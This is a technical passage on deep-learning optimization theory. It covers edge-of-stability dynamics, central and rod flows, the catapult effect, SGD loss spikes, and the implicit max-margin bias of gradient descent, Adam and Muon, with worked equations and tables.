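xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½xₜ²).

So x changes sign at every step, and its magnitude grows while y is positive and shrinks while y is negative. The table shows a run with η = 0.1, so the threshold is 20, and α = 0.5, so √(2α) = 1. In this run, s stays within about 1% of the true sharpness.

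| Step | Curvature s | Size of the oscillation, \|x\| | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 0.30 | s rises past the threshold |
| 15 | 20.66 | 0.48 | the oscillation grows faster |
| 25 | 20.92 | 1.03 | s begins to fall |
| 36 | 20.03 | 2.15 | s falls below the threshold |
| 47 | 18.85 | 0.96 | s begins to rise again |
| 60 | 19.29 | 0.25 | the oscillation keeps shrinking |
| 75 | 20.02 | 0.14 | a new cycle starts |

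The curvature overshoots in both directions because the oscillation takes time to respond. At step 36, s is nearly back at the threshold, but the oscillation is near its peak, so s keeps falling for another 11 steps.

Damian and colleagues derive the same behavior for any smooth loss with one unstable direction. Let u be the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, S the sharpness, and x the displacement along u. Then

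∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w).

The term xSu changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The term ½x²∇S doesn't change sign, and it points in the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. A step against the gradient therefore also reduces the sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the oscillation. If α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which descending the loss raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖², the two-variable system becomes

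xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ and yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²).

The valley example is the case β = 1. In continuous time, these equations are a version of the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, and every cycle repeats exactly. With finite steps, the example's cycles widen, which is why the oscillation is smaller at the end of the table than at the start. A smaller oscillation at the start of a cycle leads to a larger overshoot, because the sharpness rises for longer before the oscillation is large enough to oppose it.

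Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization. They show that under certain conditions gradient descent stays close to projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest point in a permitted set. Here the set contains the points where sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along u. Their analysis assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. It also assumes that α is positive, so it explains why sharpness stops rising at 2/η but not why it rises, and progressive sharpening still has no general explanation.

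### The central flow

Several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together, and the oscillations then interact chaotically. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) avoids tracking each oscillation by deriving an equation, called the central flow, for the average position of the weights.

With one unstable direction, the position is w + xu, where w is the average position and x averages to zero. Averaging the gradient formula above over the oscillation removes the term xSu, and what remains is ∇L + ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the average of x². The average position therefore moves according to

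dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

with time counted in steps. This is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness, and the size of the oscillation sets the strength of the penalty.

To find σ², one works out how fast the sharpness changes along this flow. By the chain rule,

dS/dt = ∇S·(dw/dt) = η(α − ½βσ²).

In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues set this rate to zero, which gives σ² = 2α/β. They take the plateau from observation at this point, and self-stabilization supplies the reason for it. Putting this value back into the flow gives

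dw/dt = −η[∇L − (∇L·∇S / ‖∇S‖²)∇S].

The bracket contains the gradient minus its component along ∇S. Training still lowers the loss, but without the motion that would raise the sharpness, so it moves along the surface where the sharpness equals 2/η.

In the valley example, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the formula for σ² predicts that x² averages 1, and the actual average over the table's 75 steps is 0.995. The central flow for that example stays at one point on the valley floor, because increasing s is the only way to lower the loss there. A network has many other directions in which it can lower its loss.

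When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Three requirements determine Σ: no eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the oscillation may involve only directions that are at the threshold, and Σ must be a valid covariance matrix. If no eigenvalue is at the threshold, Σ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. If descending the loss would lower an eigenvalue that is at the threshold, that eigenvalue falls below 2/η.

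The central flow also explains why the training loss can jump up and down while falling in the long run. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss at the average position never increases. The iterates are on the valley walls, where the loss is higher by about σ²/η on average for one unstable direction. The recorded loss is therefore a smoothly falling curve plus a contribution from the oscillation. Because the central flow must keep sharpness from exceeding its limit, it lowers the loss at any given point no faster than gradient flow would.

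### How well the central flow predicts training

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a Transformer and Mamba, a newer sequence model. The image models learned a subset of CIFAR-10 and the sequence models learned to sort. In one run with a vision Transformer, one eigenvalue reached the threshold at about step 2,900 and another at about step 3,600. The central flow's weights stayed close to those of gradient descent through both transitions, while gradient flow's weights moved steadily away. The central flow also predicted the average size of the oscillation in each unstable direction, although the individual swings looked erratic. This is good evidence that the oscillation affects the long-run path only through its average size.

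These networks are small because simulating the flow requires repeatedly estimating the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and their gradients. Cohen, Damian and colleagues expect the approximation to hold at larger scale, since the edge of stability looks much the same there, but they could not test this directly. The flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates. Large spikes can also make it inaccurate, and on some tasks errors from the neglected higher-order terms accumulate. These last two problems are more common with cross-entropy than with mean squared error.

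The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. It also uses third derivatives of the loss, which don't exist everywhere for ReLU networks. Damian and colleagues' proof assumes the loss has three continuous derivatives, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover ReLU networks either.

### Adaptive optimizers

The same averaging works for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. A simplified version is easier to follow. It uses one step size for all weights, η/√ν, where ν is a running average of the squared length of the gradient. Oscillation pushes training toward lower sharpness, as in gradient descent, and also shortens the steps, as in Adam. At the edge of stability, these effects together keep the step size on average at 2/S, the largest stable step size at the current point.

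The learning rate η then no longer sets the step size. According to the central flow, it affects the path only through the strength of the sharpness penalty, which grows with η. For example, σ² is about η²/4 if ν follows the latest gradient with no averaging. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the penalty from the flow but kept the step size at 2/S, the flow moved into sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly in the long run. A higher learning rate can therefore slow this optimizer at first but speed it up later, because it leads to flatter regions where the steps can be larger.

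Full RMSProp has a separate step size for each weight. As with Adam, these step sizes depend on past gradients, which makes a permitted region hard to define. Under the central flow, however, each weight setting w has exactly one stationary set of running averages, and in the experiments the actual averages usually approached it some time after the run reached the edge of stability. From then on, the step sizes depend mostly on the current weights and less on the run's history, which makes the region easier to define.

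But RMSProp's step sizes can adjust to keep it stable at points of any sharpness, so no fixed limit on sharpness rules out any weights. For RMSProp, the edge of stability is therefore more like a bias toward lower curvature than a restriction, and the learning rate sets the strength of that bias.

### Edge Flow and Rod Flow

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η from the moment it gets there, whereas real runs overshoot. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, restores the overshoot by giving the oscillation its own equation. The model follows the center w of the oscillation, its direction u and its size x:

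dw/dt = −½[∇L(w + xu) + ∇L(w − xu)],

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

while a third equation turns u toward the direction of greatest curvature. Time is scaled so that one step of gradient descent lasts η. Nothing in these equations requires the sharpness to stop at 2/η, but it does so because of the feedback between w and x. In a convolutional network trained on part of CIFAR-10, Edge Flow reproduced both the overshoot and the shrinking swings that followed. At its coarsest setting, it costs about three times as much to run as gradient descent.

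Marion then varied the size of Edge Flow's small initial oscillation in a three-layer network trained on 400 images. A larger initial oscillation reduced the overshoot and the accompanying loss spike, but the oscillation later settled at the same size. Simulating the flow in finer steps also suppressed the spike without changing the self-stabilization. The initial overshoot and spike are therefore sensitive to small details that seem to matter little afterward, at least in this small network.

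Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod. The rod's midpoint follows the average of the gradients at the two ends, and its length follows a separate equation. The original version was about as accurate as the central flow once a run had settled at the edge of stability, but it failed at the onset of that regime, as Marion pointed out.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, found the cause. Two consecutive iterates are apart partly because the run is oscillating and partly because it is making progress, and the original model had counted both as oscillation. The corrected half-length δ responds only to the difference between the gradients at the ends:

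dδ/dt = ½η[∇L(w + δ) − ∇L(w − δ)] − 2δ.

They also noticed that the timing of the onset depends on the computer's rounding errors. Below the threshold, each step shrinks the oscillation, which would become vanishingly small if arithmetic were exact. Rounding errors keep it at around 10⁻⁸ in their runs, and this size determines how long the oscillation takes to grow large enough to reduce the sharpness. The rod model needs a similar lower limit on δ to get the timing right.

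The central flow is an average of the corrected Rod Flow over the cycles of self-stabilization. The rod points in a single direction at any moment, but when two eigenvalues are at the threshold, it swings between their eigenvectors. Regis and Chewi averaged this oscillation over longer and longer windows in a small network with two such eigenvalues. The normalized distance between the average and the central flow's covariance matrix fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for 250 steps.

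In tests on three small image classifiers trained with mean squared error, the central flow, Edge Flow and Rod Flow all stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was the most accurate on two, and the central flow was slightly better on the third. Errors grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and about twofold when a third did, though Rod Flow and the central flow were still far more accurate than gradient flow.

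Regis and Chewi also derived a central flow for Adam and tested it alongside the corrected Rod Flow at the usual momentum setting, β₁ = 0.9. The earlier Rod Flow, from *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, had worked only up to 0.8. On two networks, the new models were 20 to 30 times closer to Adam's path than the flow that ignores oscillations, and on the third they were about six times closer. Like the central flow, Edge Flow and Rod Flow apply only to full-batch training, and neither has been proved to stay close to the real iterates.

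### Restriction or path dependence

The central flow describes full-batch gradient descent as gradient flow confined to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η, which makes the case for a restriction precise. The loss landscape and the learning rate determine this region before training starts, as a fair test of the weak geometric claim requires. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that the learning rate sets only the flow's speed and the region's boundary. Speed doesn't change the route, so to the extent that the flow is accurate, the learning rate influences the outcome only through the boundary. Marion's experiment fits this reading, since changing the details of the oscillation made little difference after the onset.

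The central flow is a differential equation, so where it ends within the region of allowed sharpness depends on where it starts. Damian and colleagues describe gradient descent at the edge of stability as implicitly minimizing the loss subject to a limit on sharpness, but this minimization is local. It can end at any of the many points in the region where the loss has stopped falling.

Regis and Chewi compared their model with the central flow on the loss √(1 + (xy)²). This loss illustrates both the restriction on where gradient descent can settle and the dependence on the path. Every point on either axis is a minimum, and the sharpness at (a, 0) is a². With a learning rate of 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4, so gradient descent can settle only at minima within distance 2 of the origin.

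| Starting point | Where gradient flow ends | Where gradient descent with η = 0.5 ends | Final sharpness under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1) | (3.00, 0) | (1.85, 0) | 3.4 |
| (1, 0.1) | (0.99, 0) | (0.99, 0) | 1.0 |
| (0.1, 1) | (0, 0.99) | (0, 0.99) | 1.0 |

The sharpness limit changes the outcome only for the run that starts at (3, 0.1), which bounces across the x-axis until the sharpness is low enough, then settles before reaching the flattest minimum, at the origin. Within the permitted region, the starting point determines which axis a run ends on and where. Every minimum here has λ = 1/2 (the origin differs only by a logarithmic factor), so the starting point selects among minima that the geometric ranking places level, which is consistent with that ranking.

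The claim fails on the landscape w₁²w₂⁴, where gradient descent from (0.5, 1) stops at a lower-ranked solution. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on sharpness is 20, and the run stays far below it. The higher-ranked solutions are also within the limit, so training overrides the ranking inside a region specified in advance.

The central flow equation contains the gradients of the loss and the sharpness, but no term that measures the volume of good solutions nearby. A ceiling on sharpness can therefore rule out some solutions without steering training toward the highest-ranked of the rest. If networks do tend toward low λ within the permitted region, the cause must be something else, such as the gradient noise in Larsson's analysis.

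A defender of the geometric account could also argue that, in a space with millions of dimensions, randomly chosen initial weights may usually lie on a path to the solutions with the most volume. Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling gives this some support. The run from (0.5, 1) would then be an unusual case, made possible by choosing the starting point by hand. The theory of the edge of stability can't settle this, because it takes the starting point as given.

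## A solvable model of large learning rates: the catapult

In runs at the edge of stability, the curvature rises to the threshold 2/η. If the learning rate is large enough, the curvature starts above that threshold. The loss then shoots up for a few steps, but often the curvature falls and training continues in a flatter region. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues named this the catapult effect in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) and explained it with a network simple enough to solve exactly.

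### The model

The network takes a single number as input and has one hidden layer of n units with no nonlinearity. Its weights are two lists of n numbers, u going into the hidden units and v coming out. For an input x, the output is fx, where f = u·v/√n. The only training example has input 1 and target 0, so the loss is ½f², which is zero whenever u and v are perpendicular.

The curvature is κ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. (Lewkowycz and colleagues write it as λ, which would clash with the learning coefficient.) At zero loss, κ equals the sharpness, and elsewhere the two differ by at most |f|/√n. One step of gradient descent is

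u ← u − (ηf/√n)v and v ← v − (ηf/√n)u.

Multiplying out the new u·v and the new squared lengths gives

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηκₜ + η²fₜ²/n)fₜ,

κₜ₊₁ = κₜ − (ηfₜ²/n)(4 − ηκₜ).

These equations are exact, and the individual weights have dropped out of them. Two numbers describe the whole run, however wide the network is.

### Three phases

In a wide network, the terms divided by n are tiny at first, so the update is approximately f ← (1 − ηκ)f, the same rule as for a quadratic loss. How training proceeds from there depends on ηκ₀, where κ₀ is the initial curvature.

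If η is below 2/κ₀, the multiplier is between −1 and 1, and f shrinks to zero before κ changes noticeably. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase, in which the network behaves like a linear model throughout training.

In the catapult phase, where η is between 2/κ₀ and 4/κ₀, |f| grows until f² is comparable to n. By then the second equation changes κ noticeably, and κ falls because 4 − ηκ is positive. Each step lowers κ by at least (η/n)(4 − ηκ₀)f², and κ can't go below zero, so the sum of f² over all steps is finite and f must tend to zero. This can't happen while κ stays above 2/η, because a small f would start growing again. The run therefore converges to a solution flat enough for its learning rate.

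If η is above 4/κ₀, 4 − ηκ is negative, κ rises instead of falling, and the loss diverges.

The catapult is short because |f| grows exponentially. If |f| doubles at each step, it grows from 1 to √n in about 3 steps when the width n is 100 and about 10 steps when n is one million. In an infinitely wide network, |f| never reaches √n, so the curvature stays fixed and training diverges at any learning rate above 2/κ₀.

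### A worked example

If n = 100, κ₀ = 2, f₀ = 1 and η = 1.5, then ηκ₀ = 3, which is in the catapult phase, and the threshold 2/η is about 1.33.

| Step | Output f | Curvature κ | Loss ½f² | Multiplier for the next f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 0.50 | −1.98 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.985 | 1.96 | −1.89 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.925 | 6.98 | −1.57 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.692 | 17.28 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.934 | 9.99 | 0.05 |
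| 5 | 0.22 | 0.155 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.152 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The loss rises to about 35 times its starting value and then collapses. It starts to fall after step 3, while the curvature κ is still above the threshold, because the term η²f²/n has grown to 0.78 and partly cancels −ηκ. By step 4, κ is below the threshold, and f keeps shrinking from then on.

The oscillation lowers the curvature by shrinking the weights. Each step multiplies u + v by 1 − ηf/√n and u − v by 1 + ηf/√n. Since f keeps changing sign, each of these vectors shrinks on one step and stretches on the next. Shrinking by 30% and then stretching by 30% leaves 91% of the original length, so the weights get smaller overall.

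The same starting point gives different results at other learning rates. With η = 0.5, one step takes f to 0.0025 and leaves κ at 1.985. With η = 1.2, the run catapults more gently and ends with κ at about 1.19. With η = 2.1, the run diverges.

### Flatter solutions without gradient noise

In this model, full-batch gradient descent with a large step size can provably move to flatter solutions without any randomness. A common explanation for flat minima had been that noise pushes SGD out of sharp ones. Noise is also what makes SGD resemble a Bayesian sampler. A preference for flat solutions is not enough to show that resemblance, because a large step size can produce the preference without noise.

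However, the model is too simple to show a change in what the network learns. Every zero-loss solution outputs zero for every input and has a learning coefficient of 1/2, so the catapult only changes which weights training reaches for the same function.

*A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) covers a much broader class of losses, but it analyzes full-batch training with a specially designed rule for adjusting the step size. For sufficiently smooth losses that are locally quadratic near their minima, the rule provably drives the loss to zero while the run moves toward flatter minima. Oscillation again causes this drift, which slows as the loss falls, so a run that converges too quickly stops drifting. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate does nothing to prevent this.

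### Tests on real networks

To test the phases in deeper networks, Lewkowycz and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel in place of κ. This kernel is a matrix that records, for each pair of training examples, how similarly their outputs respond to changes in the weights. They used mean squared error to train a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a Wide ResNet (a deep image classifier with wide layers) on CIFAR-10.

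At learning rates below 2/κ₀, the curvature stayed constant early in training, as in the lazy phase. Between 2/κ₀ and 4/κ₀, the loss rose and then fell within 10 steps, and the curvature dropped below 2/η, although in the Wide ResNet the curvature rose first. Networks with ReLU units kept training beyond the model's upper limit, up to about 12/κ₀. In a network with tanh units, which are smooth, the limit was closer to 4/κ₀. The ReLU figure is an empirical fit, and Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that ReLU units may add a second way of reducing curvature. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues call the constant "non-universal" in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023).

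They also conjectured that networks would perform best on new data in the catapult phase. For the Wide ResNet, 2/κ₀ was about 0.14, so the predicted range of learning rates was about 0.14 to 0.84. When all runs had the same number of steps, the best test accuracy fell in this range. That comparison favors large learning rates, because a run with tiny steps barely moves from its starting point. So they repeated the comparison with the number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate, and finished every run at the same low rate. The best accuracy was still in the predicted range.

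A convolutional network also did best in the catapult phase when every run had the same number of steps. Its result differed in the fairer comparison, where its accuracy was flat up to the maximum learning rate and didn't correlate with curvature. So a catapult reliably lowers the curvature in these tests, but it doesn't reliably improve performance. The comparisons used one set of initial weights for each network. In the fairer comparison, runs with smaller learning rates also had higher training accuracy, so the solutions didn't fit the training data equally well and the comparison can't show an override.

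Lewkowycz and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer on 512 MNIST images using full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise. Test accuracy was again highest at a learning rate above 2/κ₀. When they replaced the network with its linear approximation after 10 steps and continued training, the linear version matched the real network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/κ₀. In this small network, the nonlinear changes that mattered for accuracy therefore happened within the first 10 steps.

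The loss spike is less general than the drop in curvature. In *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) varied the depth and width of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and expressed the learning rate as c/S₀, where S₀ is the initial sharpness.

| Convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | Loss rises first from c = | Sharpness rises first from c = | Training diverges above c = |
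|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, width 512 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| 10 layers, width 128 | 36.8 | 39.4 | 48.5 |

The sharpness after the early phase was markedly lower once c reached about 2, regardless of depth and width. Deep, narrow networks therefore have a wide range of learning rates that reduce the sharpness without causing a spike in the loss. Kalra and Barkeshli traced this to the size of the network's initial output. When they set that output to zero, the loss began to spike at the same c for every width and depth.

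They also found that a catapult can end in the same valley where it began, although it is commonly pictured as a jump into another valley. They measured the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the weights after the catapult. At moderate learning rates, the loss on this line never rose above its starting value, even though the run itself had passed through higher losses. A barrier appeared only at learning rates at or above those where the sharpness also spiked.

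### How the catapult differs from the edge of stability

The catapult happens once, early in training. It requires an initial sharpness above 2/η and can leave the curvature far below that threshold, as in the worked example. The edge of stability does not require the sharpness to start above 2/η, and it lasts for much of training.

A single run can go through a catapult and later reach the edge of stability. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Kalra and Barkeshli saw the sharpness drop in the first few steps, stay level for a while, rise steadily and finally settle near 2/η. The flatness gained in the catapult didn't last, so the final sharpness of such a run can't be used to tell whether a catapult happened. The early jump may still have changed which part of the landscape training reached afterwards.

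The two effects probably share a mechanism, since in both of them an oscillation lowers the curvature by an amount that grows with its square. Cohen and colleagues suggest viewing the edge of stability as a "never-ending series of micro-catapults". The solvable model can't produce such a series, because with a target of zero κ can only fall. If the target is some other number y, and r = f − y is the error, the curvature follows

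κₜ₊₁ = κₜ − (η/n)(4fₜrₜ − ηκₜrₜ²).

While f is between 0 and y, the product fr is negative and κ rises. The network needs larger weights to produce a larger output, and larger weights mean higher curvature. This is a simple case of progressive sharpening. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023) analyzes the fixed points of this version and connects them to the edge of stability.

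### Spikes under SGD

With small batches, the loss often spikes many times during training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, argue that these spikes are catapults too. Each batch has its own curvature and so its own critical learning rate. In three small networks, between 94.7% and 97.3% of the steps that raised the training loss used a learning rate above the critical value for the current batch. The quadratic approximation already implies something close to this, so better evidence is that the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel dropped sharply at each spike and mostly rose or stayed level in between.

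Zhu and colleagues also triggered a series of catapults in full-batch training by raising the learning rate each time the curvature had fallen. Starting at the final learning rate would have made the network diverge. On the tasks they studied, test performance improved with each additional catapult, except when the target function varied along every direction of the input. Where performance improved, the network's function must have changed as well as its weights.

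Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out how likely a spike is in the solvable model. They gave it several training inputs sᵢ, all with target 0, and let SGD draw one at each step with probability pᵢ. While f is small compared with √n, drawing sᵢ multiplies |f| by |1 − ηκsᵢ²|. The logarithm of |f| therefore performs a random walk, and its average change per step is

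G = Σ pᵢ log|1 − ηκsᵢ²|.

The analysis assumes that no input is large enough to push the model into the divergent phase. If G is positive, |f| almost certainly grows until a large spike cuts the curvature. If every multiplier is below 1, no spike can occur. In the remaining case, G is negative but some inputs increase |f|, so a spike occurs only after an unusual run of draws. Its probability shrinks as (n/η)^(−ϑ/2), where ϑ is the positive solution of Σ pᵢ|1 − ηκsᵢ²|^ϑ = 1.

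Two of their examples show that SGD and full-batch training can behave in opposite ways on the same data.

| Inputs and probabilities | ηκ | Multipliers of \|f\| under SGD | G | Multiplier of f, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (60%), 3 (40%) | 0.4 | 0.6 and 2.6 | 0.08 | −0.68 |
| 3.74 (60%), 5.92 (40%) | 0.1 | 0.40 and 2.50 | −0.18 | −1.24 |

In the first example, full-batch training converges smoothly, while SGD is almost certain to spike. In the second, full-batch training catapults, but SGD usually converges without a spike. In this second example, ϑ is about 0.44, so a network 100 times as wide would spike only about 2.8 times less often. Spikes therefore remain plausible at realistic widths, whereas large deviations from average behavior usually become exponentially rare as a system grows.

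Gess and Heydecker also prove that, in this model, SGD is exponentially unlikely to reduce the curvature by a large amount without a spike. When G is negative, the landscape and the settings therefore don't determine the final curvature. Two runs with the same initial weights, learning rate and data can end at different curvatures because one happened to draw the large inputs several times in a row. The theory also predicts that using each drawn example k times in a row divides ϑ by k, which should make spikes much more common.

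The model leaves out much of ordinary SGD. Its batches contain one example, its inputs are single numbers, and the target for f is zero on every example, so the gradient noise disappears at every solution. Gess and Heydecker extend the results to some ReLU networks with a special initialization. In those networks, a spike can lower the curvature for positive inputs while raising it for negative ones, so it doesn't always flatten the whole landscape around the network.

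### Losses that produce no catapult

A large learning rate doesn't always cause a catapult. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares two losses that each depend on two weights, x and y, and share the same minima, the curve xy = 1. Both runs started with one weight close to zero and the other equal to 10, and used a learning rate above the stability threshold. On the first loss, gradient descent catapulted and the two weights moved closer together, which leads to a flatter minimum. On the second, which rises much more steeply away from the minima, neither happened. In neural networks, the choice of loss and activation function made a similar difference, and adding batch normalization could bring the effects back.

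The shape of the landscape still explains the outcome in these examples, but the relevant part is far from the solutions. The learning coefficient depends only on the loss close to a solution, so it can't be used to predict whether a catapult will happen on the way there.

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, studied its two-class form, the logistic loss, and the related exponential loss. They proved that a catapult phase exists for a two-layer linear network when the data consist of one input that appears with both labels. In experiments, they found the same behavior on other datasets whose classes no straight boundary can separate. A model with a single layer of weights had no catapult phase, and too large a learning rate made its loss oscillate, level off or explode.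 If a straight boundary does separate the classes, the three phases no longer apply, because the network can always lower the loss by increasing its weights, so the minimum is infinitely far away.

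## Theory for losses with no minimum: which separating direction is reached

A linear classifier with weights w gives an input x the score w·x and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Multiplying the score by the example's label, +1 or −1, gives a signed score z, which is positive when the prediction is correct. For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), averaged over the examples. If some w makes every z positive, the data are linearly separable. Doubling that w doubles every z and lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimize the loss.

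Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the gradient isn't zero at any finite w, because moving in a separating direction always lowers the loss. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent drives the loss to zero and the length of w to infinity. Although w never converges, its direction can. That direction determines every prediction, because rescaling w by a positive factor doesn't change the sign of any score. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that when inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions fit the training labels.

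### Gradient descent and the L2 margin

The L2 margin of a direction is the smallest signed score of any training example when w has length 1. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest L2 margin. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a signed score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset.

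The argument is easiest to follow with the loss e^(−z), which is close to the logistic loss when z is large. If each input is multiplied by its label, the direction of descent is

−∇L = Σ e^(−w·xₙ) xₙ.

Each example pulls w toward itself, and the pull weakens exponentially as the example's score grows. If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the second pulls about 14% as hard as the first. Once w is ten times as long, the scores are 100 and 120, and the second example's pull is negligible by comparison. Eventually only the examples with the smallest score, called support vectors, affect the direction. The starting weights also become negligible as w grows, so the limiting direction is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies ŵ. This is also consistent with the growth rate, because if the scores grow like log t, the gradients shrink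 like 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to log t.

The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Going from a million steps to a billion reduces that error by about a third. Suppose the only training example is the input (2, 1) with a positive label. Gradient descent can only add multiples of (2, 1) to the starting weights, so its limiting direction is (2, 1), which gives the new input (1, −1.5) a positive score. But if the starting weights are (0, 3) and the learning rate is 0.1, the new input's score stays negative for about 10²¹ steps. The theorem holds for any starting point, but in a run of realistic length the starting point can still determine a prediction.

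Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that the result extends to many losses that fall faster than any power of z at large scores, but not to losses with heavier tails. They also show that increasingly large steps improve the convergence rate for the exponential loss to log(t)/√t.

### Adam, Muon and other margins

Each norm, or measure of a step's length, gives its own version of steepest descent. For the loss e^(−z) and small steps, each norm also leads to its own margin, for the following reason. Let γ be the largest margin that weights of norm 1 can achieve, and let T be the sum of the learning rates so far.

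1. Each step has norm at most η, so the norm of w is at most about T.
2. Moving in the direction with the largest margin raises every signed score at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers the loss at a relative rate of at least γ. Steepest descent lowers it at least as fast, so the loss falls to about e^(−γT) or less.
3. To reach a loss that low, every signed score must be at least about γT.
4. The smallest score divided by the norm of w is therefore at least about γ, which is the maximum.

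Full-batch Adam behaves much like steepest descent in the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any weight. When gradients change slowly, Adam's m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so every weight moves by about η whatever the size of its gradient. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that Adam without its stability constant (δ, which prevents division by zero) reaches the maximum L∞ margin. The proof assumes a decaying learning rate, β₁ no larger than β₂, and an initial gradient with no zero entries. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), much faster than for gradient descent.

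With the single training example (2, 1) and starting weights of zero, both methods follow straight lines, because the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1) and Adam's division makes its two entries equal.

| | Gradient descent | Full-batch Adam, no stability constant |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of w | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| L2 margin | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| L∞ margin | 2.5 | 3 |
| Weights at which z = 15 | (6, 3) | (5, 5) |
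| Score of (1, −1.5) at those weights | 1.5 | −2.5 |

At these weights, the two classifiers have exactly the same training loss but disagree on the new input, which lies between their decision boundaries. They disagree on about 10% of all input directions.

For Muon, the relevant norm is the spectral norm. A matrix with a single row has the same spectral norm as L2 norm, so in the example above Muon would reach the same direction as gradient descent. The two directions can differ for larger matrices. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the theory to Muon and to classifiers with several classes. In its experiments, the weights learned by spectral descent aligned almost perfectly with the solution that has the largest spectral-norm margin.

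### Small constants that change the limit

These theorems leave out the small constants that practical optimizers add for numerical stability. The gradient shrinks toward zero during training, so a fixed constant eventually becomes much larger than the gradient. Adam then divides every weight's step by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent and converges to the direction with the maximum L2 margin.

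After Adam's updates become gradient-like, the classifier can take extremely long to approach the L2 solution. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show that, with a learning rate that falls like 1/√t, the time until the updates become gradient-like grows like the square of log(1/δ), while the time until the classifier approaches the L2 solution grows like a power of 1/δ. The weight vector is already long when the updates change, and from then on it grows only logarithmically, so its direction turns slowly. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets with δ as low as 10⁻¹¹, 83% of the L2-margin gap between the two kinds of solution remained when the updates had become strongly gradient-like.

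In the example with one training point, with δ = 10⁻⁸ (the default in PyTorch) and a constant learning rate of 0.001, Adam's updates start to behave differently after about 6,000 steps, when the weights are near (6, 6). The prediction for (1, −1.5) changes only after about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps, according to a continuous-time calculation. In any feasible run, the L∞ result therefore describes this classifier better than the true limit does.

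Muon has a similar constant, and it also approximates the matrix UVᵀ with a fixed number of polynomial steps, called Newton–Schulz iterations. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that Muon with both features converges to the maximum margin in the Frobenius norm, the L2 norm of the matrix's entries. For a single training input, the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1), exact Muon gives the two diagonal weights a ratio of 1, while Muon with both features eventually gives them a ratio of 2. Removing the constant but keeping the usual five iterations gives a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither maximum-margin solution.

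The proof requires a very small learning rate. For the logistic loss, with inputs of norm 1 and the default constant of 10⁻⁷, the rate must be below 10⁻⁹. The proof therefore doesn't establish which margin best describes Muon over a normal training run.

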